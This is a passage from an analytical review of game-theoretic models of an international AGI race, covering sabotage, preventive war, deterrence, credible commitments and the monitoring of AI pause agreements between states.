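For the threat to work, the state making it must be able to see how far its rival has got, recognise when progress becomes dangerous, and stop the rival. The rival must believe that the state can do all this and will leave it alone if it holds back. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that AI projects must be secure enough to keep their systems from terrorists and other non-state groups, but not so secure that foreign governments can't watch and sabotage them.

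### Sabotage as another way to race

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), a RAND paper, models the United States and China in a series of games. The first is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but sabotage is the dominant strategy, so each sabotages the other.

The running example can produce the same result. Suppose both states develop AGI at the ordinary pace, and either can give up 5 units of payoff to sabotage the other. If only one does so, its chance of coming first rises from 50 to 70 per cent. If both do, the effects cancel out.

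| Own choice | Rival's choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No sabotage | No sabotage | 60 |
| Sabotage | No sabotage | 71 |
| No sabotage | Sabotage | 44 |
| Sabotage | Sabotage | 55 |

Each state sabotages its rival whether or not the rival races, so the sabotage doesn't deter racing, and both states end up 5 worse off. Deterrence requires each state to leave its rival alone if the rival doesn't race, even though that means giving up a gain of 11.

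Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, and finds that each makes competition fiercer and the situation less stable. In Abraham and colleagues' repeated game, by contrast, the threat of retaliation made restraint easier as long as the rival had time to respond. A weapon that ended the contest would leave the rival no time to retaliate.

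In Root's last extension, the dangers of misuse, misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and proliferation accumulate, which could make cooperation possible. In Tan's model, from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the prospect of a worse disaster did not deter deployment, because a player that held back alone did not reduce its own losses. But if danger grows with each additional system and each country that has one, a state that stops keeps the total lower even if its rival continues.

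### When would a state attack?

A government considering an attack has to judge whether AI can bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on rivals and keep that position. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, list three things that an adversary of the United States might doubt: that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get it, and that it would use the advantage to threaten the adversary's survival. The attack itself might also fail. Attacking is worthwhile if

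chance possible × chance on track × chance of use × chance the attack works × loss > cost of attacking.

Each chance is conditional on the earlier possibilities being true, so "chance on track" means the chance that the rival is on track if a decisive advantage is possible.

Suppose an attack would have an 80 per cent chance of preventing a loss of 100, and the expected harm to the attacker, including the risk of retaliation, would be 20. That 20 might represent a one-in-five chance of a war as bad as the loss itself.

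| Confidence in each of the three claims | Chance that all are true | Expected loss prevented | Gain from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 80 | 60 |
| 80% | 51% | 41 | 21 |
| 63% | 25% | 20 | 0 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 10 | −10 |

A government that gives each claim a 50% chance of being true has no reason to attack, although one that was certain of them all would gain 60 by attacking. Uncertainty therefore protects the leading state, and by more than any single doubt suggests, because the probabilities multiply.

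But one piece of evidence can remove several doubts at once. If a government saw its rival's AI systems rapidly improving themselves, it might become 95 per cent sure both that a decisive advantage was possible and that the rival was on track. Even if it still thought the rival only 50 per cent likely to use the advantage, attacking would now prevent an expected loss of 36. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* likewise argues that states would be especially likely to risk war if a rival's leading AIs were plainly going through such an intelligence explosion.

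Doubt is also less likely to prevent an attack if the loss is much larger than the cost of attacking. With a loss of 1,000 and a cost of 20, a state would attack if it saw just a 2.5 per cent chance that all three claims were true. A government that expects its country to disappear may see the stakes this way, although a war between nuclear powers could harm the country just as much.

### Strike now or wait for better evidence?

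An uncertain government might prefer to wait, as a firm might delay an investment until it knows more. Suppose the government is 80 per cent confident in each of the three claims, so attacking now is worth 21. Suppose also that within a year it will learn whether a decisive advantage is possible and whether its rival is on track. It can then choose to attack only if both are true, and there is a 64 per cent chance that they are. If an attack would still have an 80 per cent chance of working, waiting is worth 28.

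But during that year the rival may improve its defences or win the race. If waiting would reduce the chance that an attack works to below 66 per cent, the government does better to attack now. Uncertainty therefore gives a state reason to wait only if it will still be able to attack later. A state that expects to lose the opportunity may attack on evidence that it would otherwise have wanted to check.

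### Can war start when nothing is uncertain?

Two states may fail to reach a bargain that avoids fighting even if they have complete information about each other. *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), by the political scientist Robert Powell, shows how a shift in power can cause this breakdown, as Patell and Guest note.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 a year for two years. The state that is ahead today has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war now, which would give it the prize for both years. Fighting costs each side 20, so war now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120 to the leading state. Next year its rival will have a powerful AI, and the leading state's chance of winning will drop to 10 per cent. Fighting would then be worth 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10 to it, so the rival could keep the whole prize that year.

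The most the rival can offer for peace is this year's whole prize, worth 100. The declining state would get 120 from war, so it goes to war. If the rival could commit to handing over 65 in each of the two years, the declining state would get 130 and the rival would get 70, compared with 40 from a war. Both would prefer this agreement, but it fails because the rival would have no reason to keep its word once it was stronger.

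Doubt about the shift can make peace possible here. Suppose both states think the rival's AI has an even chance of success. If it fails, the declining state will still be strong next year, and the rival will have to offer it at least 50. Peace could then be worth 125 to the declining state, slightly more than war. With these numbers, the two states can avoid war if the chance that the AI succeeds is below 60 per cent.

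### When does the threat deter?

In Powell's account, the shift in power will happen whatever anyone does. But a state developing AI can choose to stop, so a threat might prevent the shift rather than just lead to war over it.

Suppose a state gains 50 if it races without being caught and loses 100 if its rival attacks. Suppose also that the rival attacks whenever it detects racing. If the chance of detection is D, racing is worth

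50(1 − D) − 100D = 50 − 150D.

If restraint is worth zero, the threat deters racing only if D is above one third.

This assumes that a state that holds back is safe. If its rival attacks it by mistake 20 per cent of the time, restraint is worth −20, and D has to exceed about 47 per cent. Each additional percentage point of mistaken attacks raises the required D by two thirds of a point. A nervous rival that attacks on weaker evidence may therefore deter less, because deterrence depends on how much holding back reduces a state's risk of being attacked.

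The rival's own doubt also weakens its threat to attack. If it would act on only 60 per cent of the advances it detected, because it was unsure whether they mattered, the chance of detection would have to exceed 56 per cent to deter the leading state, even if the rival never attacked by mistake. If its doubts were as great as in the last row of the attacker's table, it would never attack, so even certain detection would not deter the leading state. The rival's doubt can therefore encourage the leading state to race by making an attack less likely.

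### What happens when each side anticipates the other?

Each of these calculations holds one side's behaviour fixed. *Known Unknowns* (2014), by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, analyses both sides together. They point out that many large shifts in power come from military investments, which states choose to make. If a rival can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it, and peace holds. If the investment can stay hidden, the state may be tempted to complete it before its rival can respond, and the rival, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro apply the argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which the US government justified by citing weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

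The two worked examples can be combined in the same way. State 1 may race in secret, while State 2 relies on intelligence that raises an alarm 60 per cent of the time if State 1 is racing and 20 per cent of the time if it isn't. The payoffs are as before.

If State 2 attacked after every alarm, racing would be worth −40 to State 1 and restraint −20, so State 1 would hold back. But every alarm would then be false, and State 2 would have no reason to attack. If State 2 never attacked, State 1 would race, which would give State 2 a reason to attack. In equilibrium, State 1 therefore races some of the time and State 2 attacks after 71 per cent of alarms, and neither can gain by changing its rate.

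How often State 1 races depends on how confident State 2 is that success would bring a decisive advantage and that State 1 would use it.

| State 2's confidence | How often State 1 races | How often State 2 attacks | Share of attacks that hit a restrained state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Always | Never | – |
| 30% | 63% | 32% | 17% |
| 50% | 25% | 21% | 50% |
| 100% | 10% | 17% | 75% |

Doubt ends the attacks only when it is strong enough to remove the threat, as in the top row. Below that level, more doubt leads to more racing and more attacks, because State 1 exploits State 2's hesitation by racing more often, until an alarm is convincing enough for State 2 to act on. Doubt appears to make attacks less likely in the calculation for the attacker alone because that calculation leaves out State 1's response.

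The pattern depends partly on which state has doubts. The table assumes that State 1 always expects to gain 50 from racing undetected. If both states doubt that the technology can bring a decisive advantage, State 1's expected gain falls too. When State 2's confidence is 50 per cent, halving that gain to 25 reduces the attack rate from 21 to 14 per cent, but State 1 still races 25 per cent of the time.

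Even with complete confidence about the technology, three quarters of the attacks hit a state that was holding back. State 2 attacks because a one-in-four chance that the alarm is right is enough to justify attacking. If attacks always worked, a one-in-five chance would be enough, and the share of mistaken attacks would rise to 80 per cent. Debs and Monteiro similarly find that when preventive wars are more effective, they are more likely to be fought against states that aren't arming.

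Better intelligence helps both sides. If the alarm sounded 90 per cent of the time when State 1 was racing and 5 per cent of the time when it wasn't, racing would fall from 10 to about 2 per cent and attacks from 17 to 2.5 per cent. A binding commitment by State 2 to attack after every alarm is a much worse remedy. With the original intelligence, it would stop all racing, but false alarms would still lead State 2 to attack 20 per cent of the time.

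### Is a decisive advantage possible?

Disagreements about MAIM are often about different probabilities in these calculations. Some writers doubt that AI could bring a decisive advantage. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI. To disarm a nuclear-armed rival, a state would need to destroy almost all of the rival's weapons at once or block nearly every missile, and it could not rehearse either under real conditions. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from outside networks. A state with AGI might become far richer and stronger in conventional weapons and still be unable to invade a nuclear-armed rival safely.

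In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give other reasons for doubt. Rivals could steal a leading AI model or cheaply imitate it, so a large lead might not last. An intelligence explosion could create a bigger gap, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI, in which case nobody would have the advantage.

If both sides accept these arguments, the attacker has little reason to strike and the racer has less to gain. The situation is more dangerous if their beliefs differ. In the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. Leaders who fear that a rival will soon be able to disarm its enemies could attack even if no AI could ever make that possible.

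Leaders might also be too sceptical. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that, without direct experience of superintelligence, they will probably dismiss it as science fiction. Such scepticism would make preventive war less likely, but it may lead them to underestimate the danger of losing control. It would also weaken MAIM, which needs both sides to take superintelligence seriously.

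### Can a state see what its rival is doing?

Other critics accept that a decisive advantage may be possible but doubt that anyone could tell when a rival was close to it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises this difficulty. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A secret cyberattack could also leave a state overconfident in a crisis because it wouldn't know that an enemy had already compromised its systems.

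Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the Perry World House collection, trace the problem to AI's many uses. Civilian and military systems are often functionally identical, so a rival might have to examine a country's commercial and military secrets to tell them apart. Private development adds to the confusion. Patell and Guest cite a finding that Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated Google DeepMind's achievements as evidence of American state power. A country could therefore be attacked over a company's project that its government didn't control.

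*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a co-author of a RAND commentary on MAIM, argues that neither side would know when the other had reached the critical moment. Each would watch the other with growing suspicion, and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In the worked example, this means both missed advances and false alarms. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how a state that suspects its rival of hiding a training run might wrongly conclude that a particular data centre is training the most advanced system yet. It might then fire missiles at the data centre and risk nuclear war.

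Detection may also become harder over time. As algorithms and chips improve and developers learn to spread training across many sites, they may no longer need the huge data centres that make today's projects visible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that MAIM could slow progress for a while but not stop it permanently.

### Would the winner use its advantage?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states cannot trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest reply that an adversary only has to be confident enough in American restraint that war seems the worse choice.

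Reassurance could change the attacker's decision. If a government is 80 per cent confident that a decisive advantage is possible, and equally confident that its rival is on track to gain one, it attacks only if it sees more than a 39 per cent chance that the rival would use the advantage. Reducing that estimate from 50 to 35 per cent would be enough to prevent the attack, even though the government would still be deeply suspicious. Reassurance would be easier still if the government thought the advantage would be temporary, because it would then have to last only until the government caught up.

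Doubt about the technology is also less of a problem for this approach. A state that doesn't intend to threaten others loses nothing by convincing them of that, and it can still deter a rival's race. But it may be hard for a state to supply convincing evidence, since its leaders may change, and so may their aims once they have overwhelming power.

### Would an attack work?

MAIM assumes that sabotage is cheaper and more likely to succeed than the alternatives, such as investing heavily in a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this. They say that even states at war have rarely done severe, targeted damage with cyberattacks, and that an advanced AI project could use its own systems to find and repair weaknesses. Better surveillance could also prevent covert sabotage on the ground. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, only missiles would remain.

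An attacker would then need to be much surer that its claims about its rival were true. If a missile strike also worked 80 per cent of the time but carried an expected loss of 60 because of the danger of nuclear war, a state with a loss of 100 at stake would attack only if it were at least 75 per cent sure that all three claims were true. If it were equally confident in each claim, it would need to be about 91 per cent sure of each. The leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes either starting a war over seemingly harmless activity as hard to imagine. But it also notes that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

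A covert attack would be less risky for the attacker because the victim might not know whom to blame. Mueller notes that this makes threats of retaliation less effective at protecting AI projects. Secrecy also weakens the attack as a warning, because a state that mistakes sabotage for an engineering failure won't learn that racing can provoke attacks.

### Would the racing state believe the threat?

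Deterrence requires the racing state to expect an attack if it crosses a red line and peace if it doesn't. *Refining MAIM*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out the usual conditions: a red line that both sides understand and a credible commitment to respond when someone crosses it. MIRI argues that MAIM in its present form doesn't meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

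*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that a state might race in the hope of reaching superintelligence before its rival could strike, and then using it to block the attack. Faster progress would make that gamble more attractive, because the rival would have less time to notice and decide whether to strike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry about human error because, as in nuclear crises, there may always be some official who never hears that a red line exists.

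Hendrycks and Khoja, who support MAIM, say that its stability requires the right supporting measures. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether governments could make red lines clear and progress visible soon enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence, because they can't tell whether it or an unrestrained race is more likely to end in nuclear war. Deterrence might allow more time to make AI safer, but rivals might use that time to build systems for policing and overpowering each other, which could encourage the desire for power that makes AI dangerous.

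### Does a faster race reduce the danger?

If doubt about capabilities makes deterrence unstable, ending that doubt quickly might help. In the Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when states could easily misjudge each other. A faster and more transparent race might be safer because it could produce shared expectations. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed is itself the danger, because competitors neglect safety and security, and because a state that thinks its nuclear deterrent is about to fail may feel it must strike first.

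The combined example gives some support to each view. State 2 attacks most often when confidence is low but not negligible, as Kreps's argument suggests, and better intelligence makes both racing and attacks rarer. But when confidence rises from 20 to 30 per cent, State 2 goes from never attacking to attacking about a third of the time. Clearer evidence is therefore dangerous at first, and a faster race leaves less time to respond to it. A faster race also isn't necessarily more transparent, because closely matched rivals have good reason to hide what they are doing.

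*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a strategy that doesn't depend on resolving these doubts. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. In the attacker's calculation, this would reduce a state's loss if its rival succeeds. If that loss fell from 100 to 40, a state that was 80 per cent confident in each of the three claims would no longer attack, because the expected loss it would prevent is only 16, less than the 20 it would lose by attacking.

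Resilience can also make racing less risky. If a more resilient programme cut the racing state's loss from an attack to 40, its rival would have to detect racing more than 56 per cent of the time to deter it, up from one third.

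## Can a state prove that it is holding back?

To keep a rival from racing or attacking, a state may have to convince the rival that it would not abuse a decisive strategic advantage and is not secretly working towards one. A promise alone proves neither, because an insincere state could make the same promise. A state can support claims about its intentions by putting up something it would lose if it broke its word. To support claims about its conduct, it usually has to let others inspect what it is doing.

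### A game about intentions

The appendices to *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, contain a set of small games in which a leading state and its rival both know that the leader is on course for a decisive advantage. The leader is either restrained, in which case it would gain nothing by using the advantage to threaten its rival's survival, or aggressive, in which case it would gain a lot. Only the leader knows which. It sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the leader gets the advantage and decides whether to use it.

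Suppose each side would lose 20 in a war, the rival would lose 100 if it were overpowered, and an aggressive leader would gain 60 by overpowering it. If the leader gets the advantage and doesn't use it, both sides get zero. Without a signal, the rival attacks if it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that the leader is aggressive.

One possible signal is for the leader to tie its hands with a commitment that carries a penalty, P, only if broken. The usual example is a public promise that voters and other governments would punish the leader for breaking. A restrained leader would keep the promise anyway. An aggressive leader gets 60 − P by breaking it and zero by keeping it, so it keeps the promise if P is at least 60. With a penalty that large, both kinds of leader promise restraint and keep the promise, so the rival has no reason to attack.

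The rival is safe in this case, but it has learned nothing about what the leader wants. The promise would separate the two kinds of leader only if an aggressive one refused to make it, even though refusing would bring a war in which it would lose 20. So far an aggressive leader has no reason to refuse, because it could make the promise, keep it and get zero.

Patell and Guest therefore add another feature. An aggressive leader may dread leaving its advantage unused, because its rival might later build powerful AI of its own. Let r be the loss it expects from that. An aggressive leader that promises restraint now gets 60 − P if it breaks the promise and −r if it keeps it. It prefers to refuse and fight, for −20, only if

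60 − P ≤ −20 and −r ≤ −20.

The penalty must therefore be at least 80 (the gain from domination plus the cost of war), and r must be at least 20 (the cost of war).

| Penalty (P) | Loss from leaving the advantage unused (r) | Promise, then break it | Promise and keep it | Refuse and fight | What an aggressive leader does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −20 | Promises, then breaks its word |
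| 100 | 10 | −40 | −10 | −20 | Promises and keeps its word |
| 100 | 30 | −40 | −30 | −20 | Refuses and fights |

The promise reveals the leader's intentions only in the last row, where an aggressive leader ends up at war. In the middle row, the rival never learns what kind of leader it faces, but there is no war. A state that wants peace should therefore care more about making the penalty large enough to make any leader keep the promise than about proving that its current leaders mean well.

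### Other ways to pay for credibility

Sunk costs, which a state pays at once and cannot recover whatever it does later, can't prove that a state is holding back in this game. An aggressive leader would pay up to 80 to avoid a war and go on to dominate its rival, while a restrained leader would pay at most 20 because it gains only the avoidance of war. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive leader would therefore deter the restrained one too. Installment costs, such as the upkeep of a foreign military base, are due later, but they don't depend on how the state behaves either, so they fail for the same reason.

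Reducible costs are more promising. The state pays up front and gets the money back if it keeps its commitment. For example, Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house a large number of its AI chips in territory it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This arrangement would not depend on American voters wanting to punish their government for breaking a promise to an adversary. But a state with overwhelming power might take the chips back by force, unless the host destroyed them as soon as it saw an attack.

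A state could also try to make domination impossible instead of expensive, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI systems that refuse to help overpower another country, or weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. The rival would have to be sure that the systems it knew about worked as described and that there were no others. It would also have to worry about successors, because a system that refuses to help with domination might still help build one that doesn't. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably.

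### When power outgrows the promise

All these signals are less convincing when the prize is a decisive advantage, because the prize may be far larger than any penalty a government would accept. If domination were worth 600 to an aggressive leader instead of 60, the penalty for breaking a promise would have to be ten times as large. The penalty may also shrink as the leader's power grows. A sum that seems enormous today may be trivial to a country that AI has made much richer, and other governments may have no way to punish a state that no longer needs them.

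Intentions may also change. An election can bring in a new government, and power can change the one already in office. Suppose the rival in the game is certain that the leader is restrained today, but sees a 5 per cent chance each year that it will turn aggressive. If the advantage is five years away, the chance that the leader will have turned by then is about 23 per cent. That is above the 20 per cent limit, so the rival attacks even though it trusts the leader today.

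A leader that turned aggressive would face the same penalty as one that had been aggressive from the start, so it would still keep the promise if P is 60 or more. Patell and Guest nevertheless present such a change as a threat even to the agreement in which both kinds of leader keep their word. The change is dangerous if the rival has relied on the leader's good character, or if the new leaders value domination at more than the penalty. These risks are another reason to prefer commitments that bind whoever is in office.

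### Why doubt makes reassurance easier

So far the rival has been certain that the leader will get a decisive advantage. Reassurance is hardest in this case, and a real rival would probably be less sure. Each doubt makes an attack less worthwhile, as in the attacker's calculation in the previous section, so partial reassurance may be enough.

Suppose the rival thinks the leader is equally likely to be restrained, to value domination at 60, or to value it at 600. No feasible penalty would deter a leader that valued domination at 600, but a penalty of 70 would deter one that valued it at 60. The chance that the leader would use its advantage would then fall from 67 to 33 per cent. A rival that was sure the leader would get the advantage would still attack, because the highest chance it will accept is 20 per cent. If the rival thought the leader had only an even chance of getting the advantage,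 that limit would be 40 per cent, and the same penalty would prevent a war.

This helps explain why Patell and Guest recommend combining several modest measures. The United States could appoint military leaders with a record of restraint, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow, and give Congress more say over the use of force. The last measure leaves a gap for covert action, because a president can limit advance notice of some operations to eight members of Congress. Some measures could also backfire. For example, a new rule about how the Pentagon may use AI-designed weapons might lead China to think such weapons are coming.

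Reassurance about intentions can also slow the race itself. Like an agreement to share the benefits of AGI, it would raise B, the value of coming second, and so reduce the racing gain.

### How long does a state have to catch a cheat?

A government convinced that its rival means well could still want to know whether the rival is keeping an agreement to slow down. In the running example with c = 10, the threat of retaliation kept restraint stable as long as AGI was less than 62.5 per cent likely to arrive before the rival could respond. If AGI has a 35 per cent chance of arriving each year, a state can therefore take up to about 27 months to discover a breach and react. At 60 per cent a year, it has about 13 months.

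That calculation assumes that a state cheating in the third year of an agreement would progress no faster than one cheating in the first. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) drops this assumption. It models a leader and a follower, six months behind, that agree to pause their most advanced AI research. Before the pause, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, picking up what the leader has already worked out. Diffusion closes about 11 per cent of the gap in capability each month and accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress.

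If the leader stops, the follower needs more than six months to catch up, because it has less left to copy as it gets closer. When the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the formula is

catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u,

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. At u = 3.9, the ratio is 2, so a six-month lead gives the leader 12 months. In the full model, own research speeds up over time, and Gan chooses its parameters so that the catch-up time is again 12 months.

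If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but their computing power keeps growing. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later in the pause therefore has more chips, and its own research goes faster. This extra speed matters most when the follower has nearly caught up and has little left to copy. A follower that starts cheating at the beginning of the pause needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position, compared with 8.61 months if it starts after a year and 5.74 months if it starts after two. The leader has that long to respond, assuming that it can restart its own programme at once.

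### What monitoring can deter

Each country in Gan's model gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats without provoking a response gets 3.2, and the other, which keeps waiting, gets 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the agreement needs monitoring. If inspectors discover a secret advance within the response window, the other country restarts and the cheating country gets only the racing payoff of 1.0.

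Let q be the chance of discovery in time. A country has no reason to cheat if

3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q ≤ 2.5,

which requires q to be at least 32 per cent. Discoveries come at random, at an average rate that depends on how much the countries spend on monitoring. To reach 32 per cent within 12 months, inspectors would need to discover cheating after about 31 months on average. With a shorter window, they have to work faster.

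But monitoring is expensive. Before monitoring costs, the agreement is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, this gives an average discovery time of 18 months, which is enough for deterrence only if the window is at least 6.89 months. The window falls to that length after 18.9 months.

| Months since the pause began | Response window (months) | Average time to discovery needed (months) | Cost of monitoring to each country | Can the agreement hold? |
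|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | 1.80 | No |

In the last row, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. In the earlier rows, "can hold" means only that keeping the agreement is an equilibrium. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, so the agreement holds only if each country expects the other to comply.

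Deterrence in this model is also weaker than it may sound. A country that cheated at the minimum level of monitoring would get away with it 68 per cent of the time. The 32 per cent risk of being caught is just enough to cancel the gain from cheating, so the country doesn't cheat. A government that insisted on a 90 per cent chance of discovery within the first 12 months would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it.

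### What moves the date?

The table gives the last month in which the agreement can hold when one feature of Gan's example changes.

| Change | Last month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can never hold |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The country that discovers cheating needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
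| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It can never hold |

Cheaper monitoring lets countries monitor each other more closely for the same money. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that a country that cheated could not catch up before the pause ended. Joint safety research makes the agreement worth more. In Gan's example, it reduces the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10 to 6.8 per cent, which raises each country's payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, both countries are willing to pay more to prevent it, and the critical window falls from 6.89 months to 5.44.

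Equal computing power is the most worrying case in the table for an agreement between the United States and China. A follower six months behind but with as many chips as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, because it wouldn't depend on copying the leader. Even then, halving the price of monitoring would make an agreement possible at the start.

These dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. Gan chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring as illustrations, and says there is no evidence on how much countries value survival and control. The six-month lag and the catch-up time come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose Plan A proposes a five-year pause between the United States and China. A more secure result than the dates is that the window eventually becomes too short if computing power grows while everything else stays fixed.

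The dates depend heavily on how dangerous a race would be. Racing carries a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in the main game, but 80 per cent in the physical part of Gan's model. If governments believed the higher figure, a country that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart would not be believable, so no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. The agreement could hold only from month 6.1, when safety research had made a race survivable enough for the threat to be believable, until month 10.4. A very great danger can make an agreement harder to enforce, even though it makes the agreement more valuable.

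The model also assumes that overtaking the leader's paused programme is decisive. Even if a follower cheated from the start and the leader never responded, the leader would still reach the final stage of AI development first after resuming on schedule. A breach therefore matters only if a temporary lead is useful, for example because a state could use it to attack.

### What the monitoring model leaves uncertain

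The countries in Gan's model don't know whether a catastrophe will happen or when inspectors will discover a breach, and neither can directly see whether the other is cheating. But they know each other's payoffs, the danger, the rate at which chips accumulate and the size of the gap, so they have no private intentions, no disagreement about the danger and nothing to learn about it. In Patell and Guest's game, intentions are hidden but everyone can see the signal. Governments in a real agreement would be unsure of both their rival's compliance and its intentions, and one that feared its rival was aggressive would probably also want stricter monitoring.

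Gan's inspectors never make mistakes either. A rough calculation with his payoffs suggests how much this matters. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a false report will break up an agreement both countries are keeping, and nothing else changes, the agreement is worth 2.35 before monitoring costs. That makes cheating more tempting and reduces what each country will pay to prevent it. The critical window rises from 6.9 to about 9.8 months, and the last month falls from 18.9 to about 8. Gan lists false findings among the limits of his model, along with uncertainty about capabilities and the possibility that a pause would change how many chips countries buy. He adds that repeated renewals could make agreement easier, because countries would have more future cooperation to lose.

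### The danger of being inspected

The only drawbacks of monitoring in this model are the money and effort it takes. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), as Gan summarises it, that monitoring may also make the monitored country less secure. Inspectors need to see enough to confirm that a country is complying, but what they see may help its rival to attack it. A country may therefore refuse an agreement that it wants and would keep.

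We can add this loss to Gan's example by supposing that each country values the secrets it would expose at 0.5, a third of its gain from the agreement. That leaves only 1.0 for monitoring, so the critical window rises to about 10.3 months and the agreement fails before month 6. If the secrets are worth more than about 0.64, the agreement cannot begin. The result would be worse if more thorough inspections exposed more secrets, because each extra inspection meant to deter cheating would then add to the loss.

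Inspection could also shorten the window directly, because inspectors could bring home the leader's research methods and help the follower catch up faster. In the models of uncertain capability, revealing who is ahead can also make closely matched rivals less careful. An agreement therefore needs inspectors who can answer a narrow question, such as whether a data centre is training a new model, without learning much else.

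That is especially hard when civilian and military AI look so alike. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe therefore propose something less ambitious than limiting AI. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would make military systems easy to distinguish from civilian ones, for example with different hardware or watermarks that outsiders can check. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid exclusion from valuable markets. Inspectors would then need to see fewer secrets, but the distinction would not by itself show that either country had stopped training more powerful models.

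### Could the chips do the reporting?

*Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a possible technical remedy, in which AI chips carry a second processor inside a tamper-resistant casing. This processor could generate checkable claims about what the chip had done and would do. A country might then prove that it had not run a forbidden training programme without giving inspectors full access to its data centres.

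Each country would still have to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each supply one, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. An international body would oversee the factories, keep a register of chips and test a random sample. If it tested one device in a thousand, it would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. This would move much of the inspection from data centres to factories, but somebody would still have to search for secret stocks of ordinary chips.

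Their appendix contains a simple model of what such assurance would achieve. Two countries are keeping an agreement, which is worth 1 to each. If one cheats, the other finds out eventually and a race follows. Winning the race is worth W, and both losing it and suffering a catastrophe are worth zero. If d is the chance of catastrophe and s is the chance that the first to cheat would win, the agreement is stable if

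W × (1 − d) × s < 1.

With W = 1.5 and d = 10 per cent, s has to be below 74 per cent. Suppose poor monitoring gives a cheat enough time to build a lead that wins 90 per cent of the time. Cheating is then worth about 1.22, and the agreement fails. If the chips reveal cheating soon enough to reduce that chance to 60 per cent, cheating is worth 0.81 and the agreement holds. Assurance changes the result even though neither country has become less ambitious or more worried. (The appendix says that an agreement is stable at any value of s if d is above 1/W. The inequality actually gives 1 − 1/W, which is 33 per cent in this example and not 67.)

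The same inequality shows why a leader might refuse to join an equal agreement. If the leader would win a race 80 per cent of the time, racing is worth 1.08 to it, slightly more than the agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker country could offer concessions, which in this case would have to be worth at least 0.08 to the leader.

Stronger technical control does not always make an agreement more stable. Chips that only report violations leave both countries with large amounts of unrestricted computing power, so if the agreement collapsed, a sudden and dangerous race could follow. Chips that block forbidden work avoid that problem as long as they work properly. But a country that bypassed the block could gain a large advantage, since its rival's chips would still be restricted. Fear of such a flaw might keep countries from signing.

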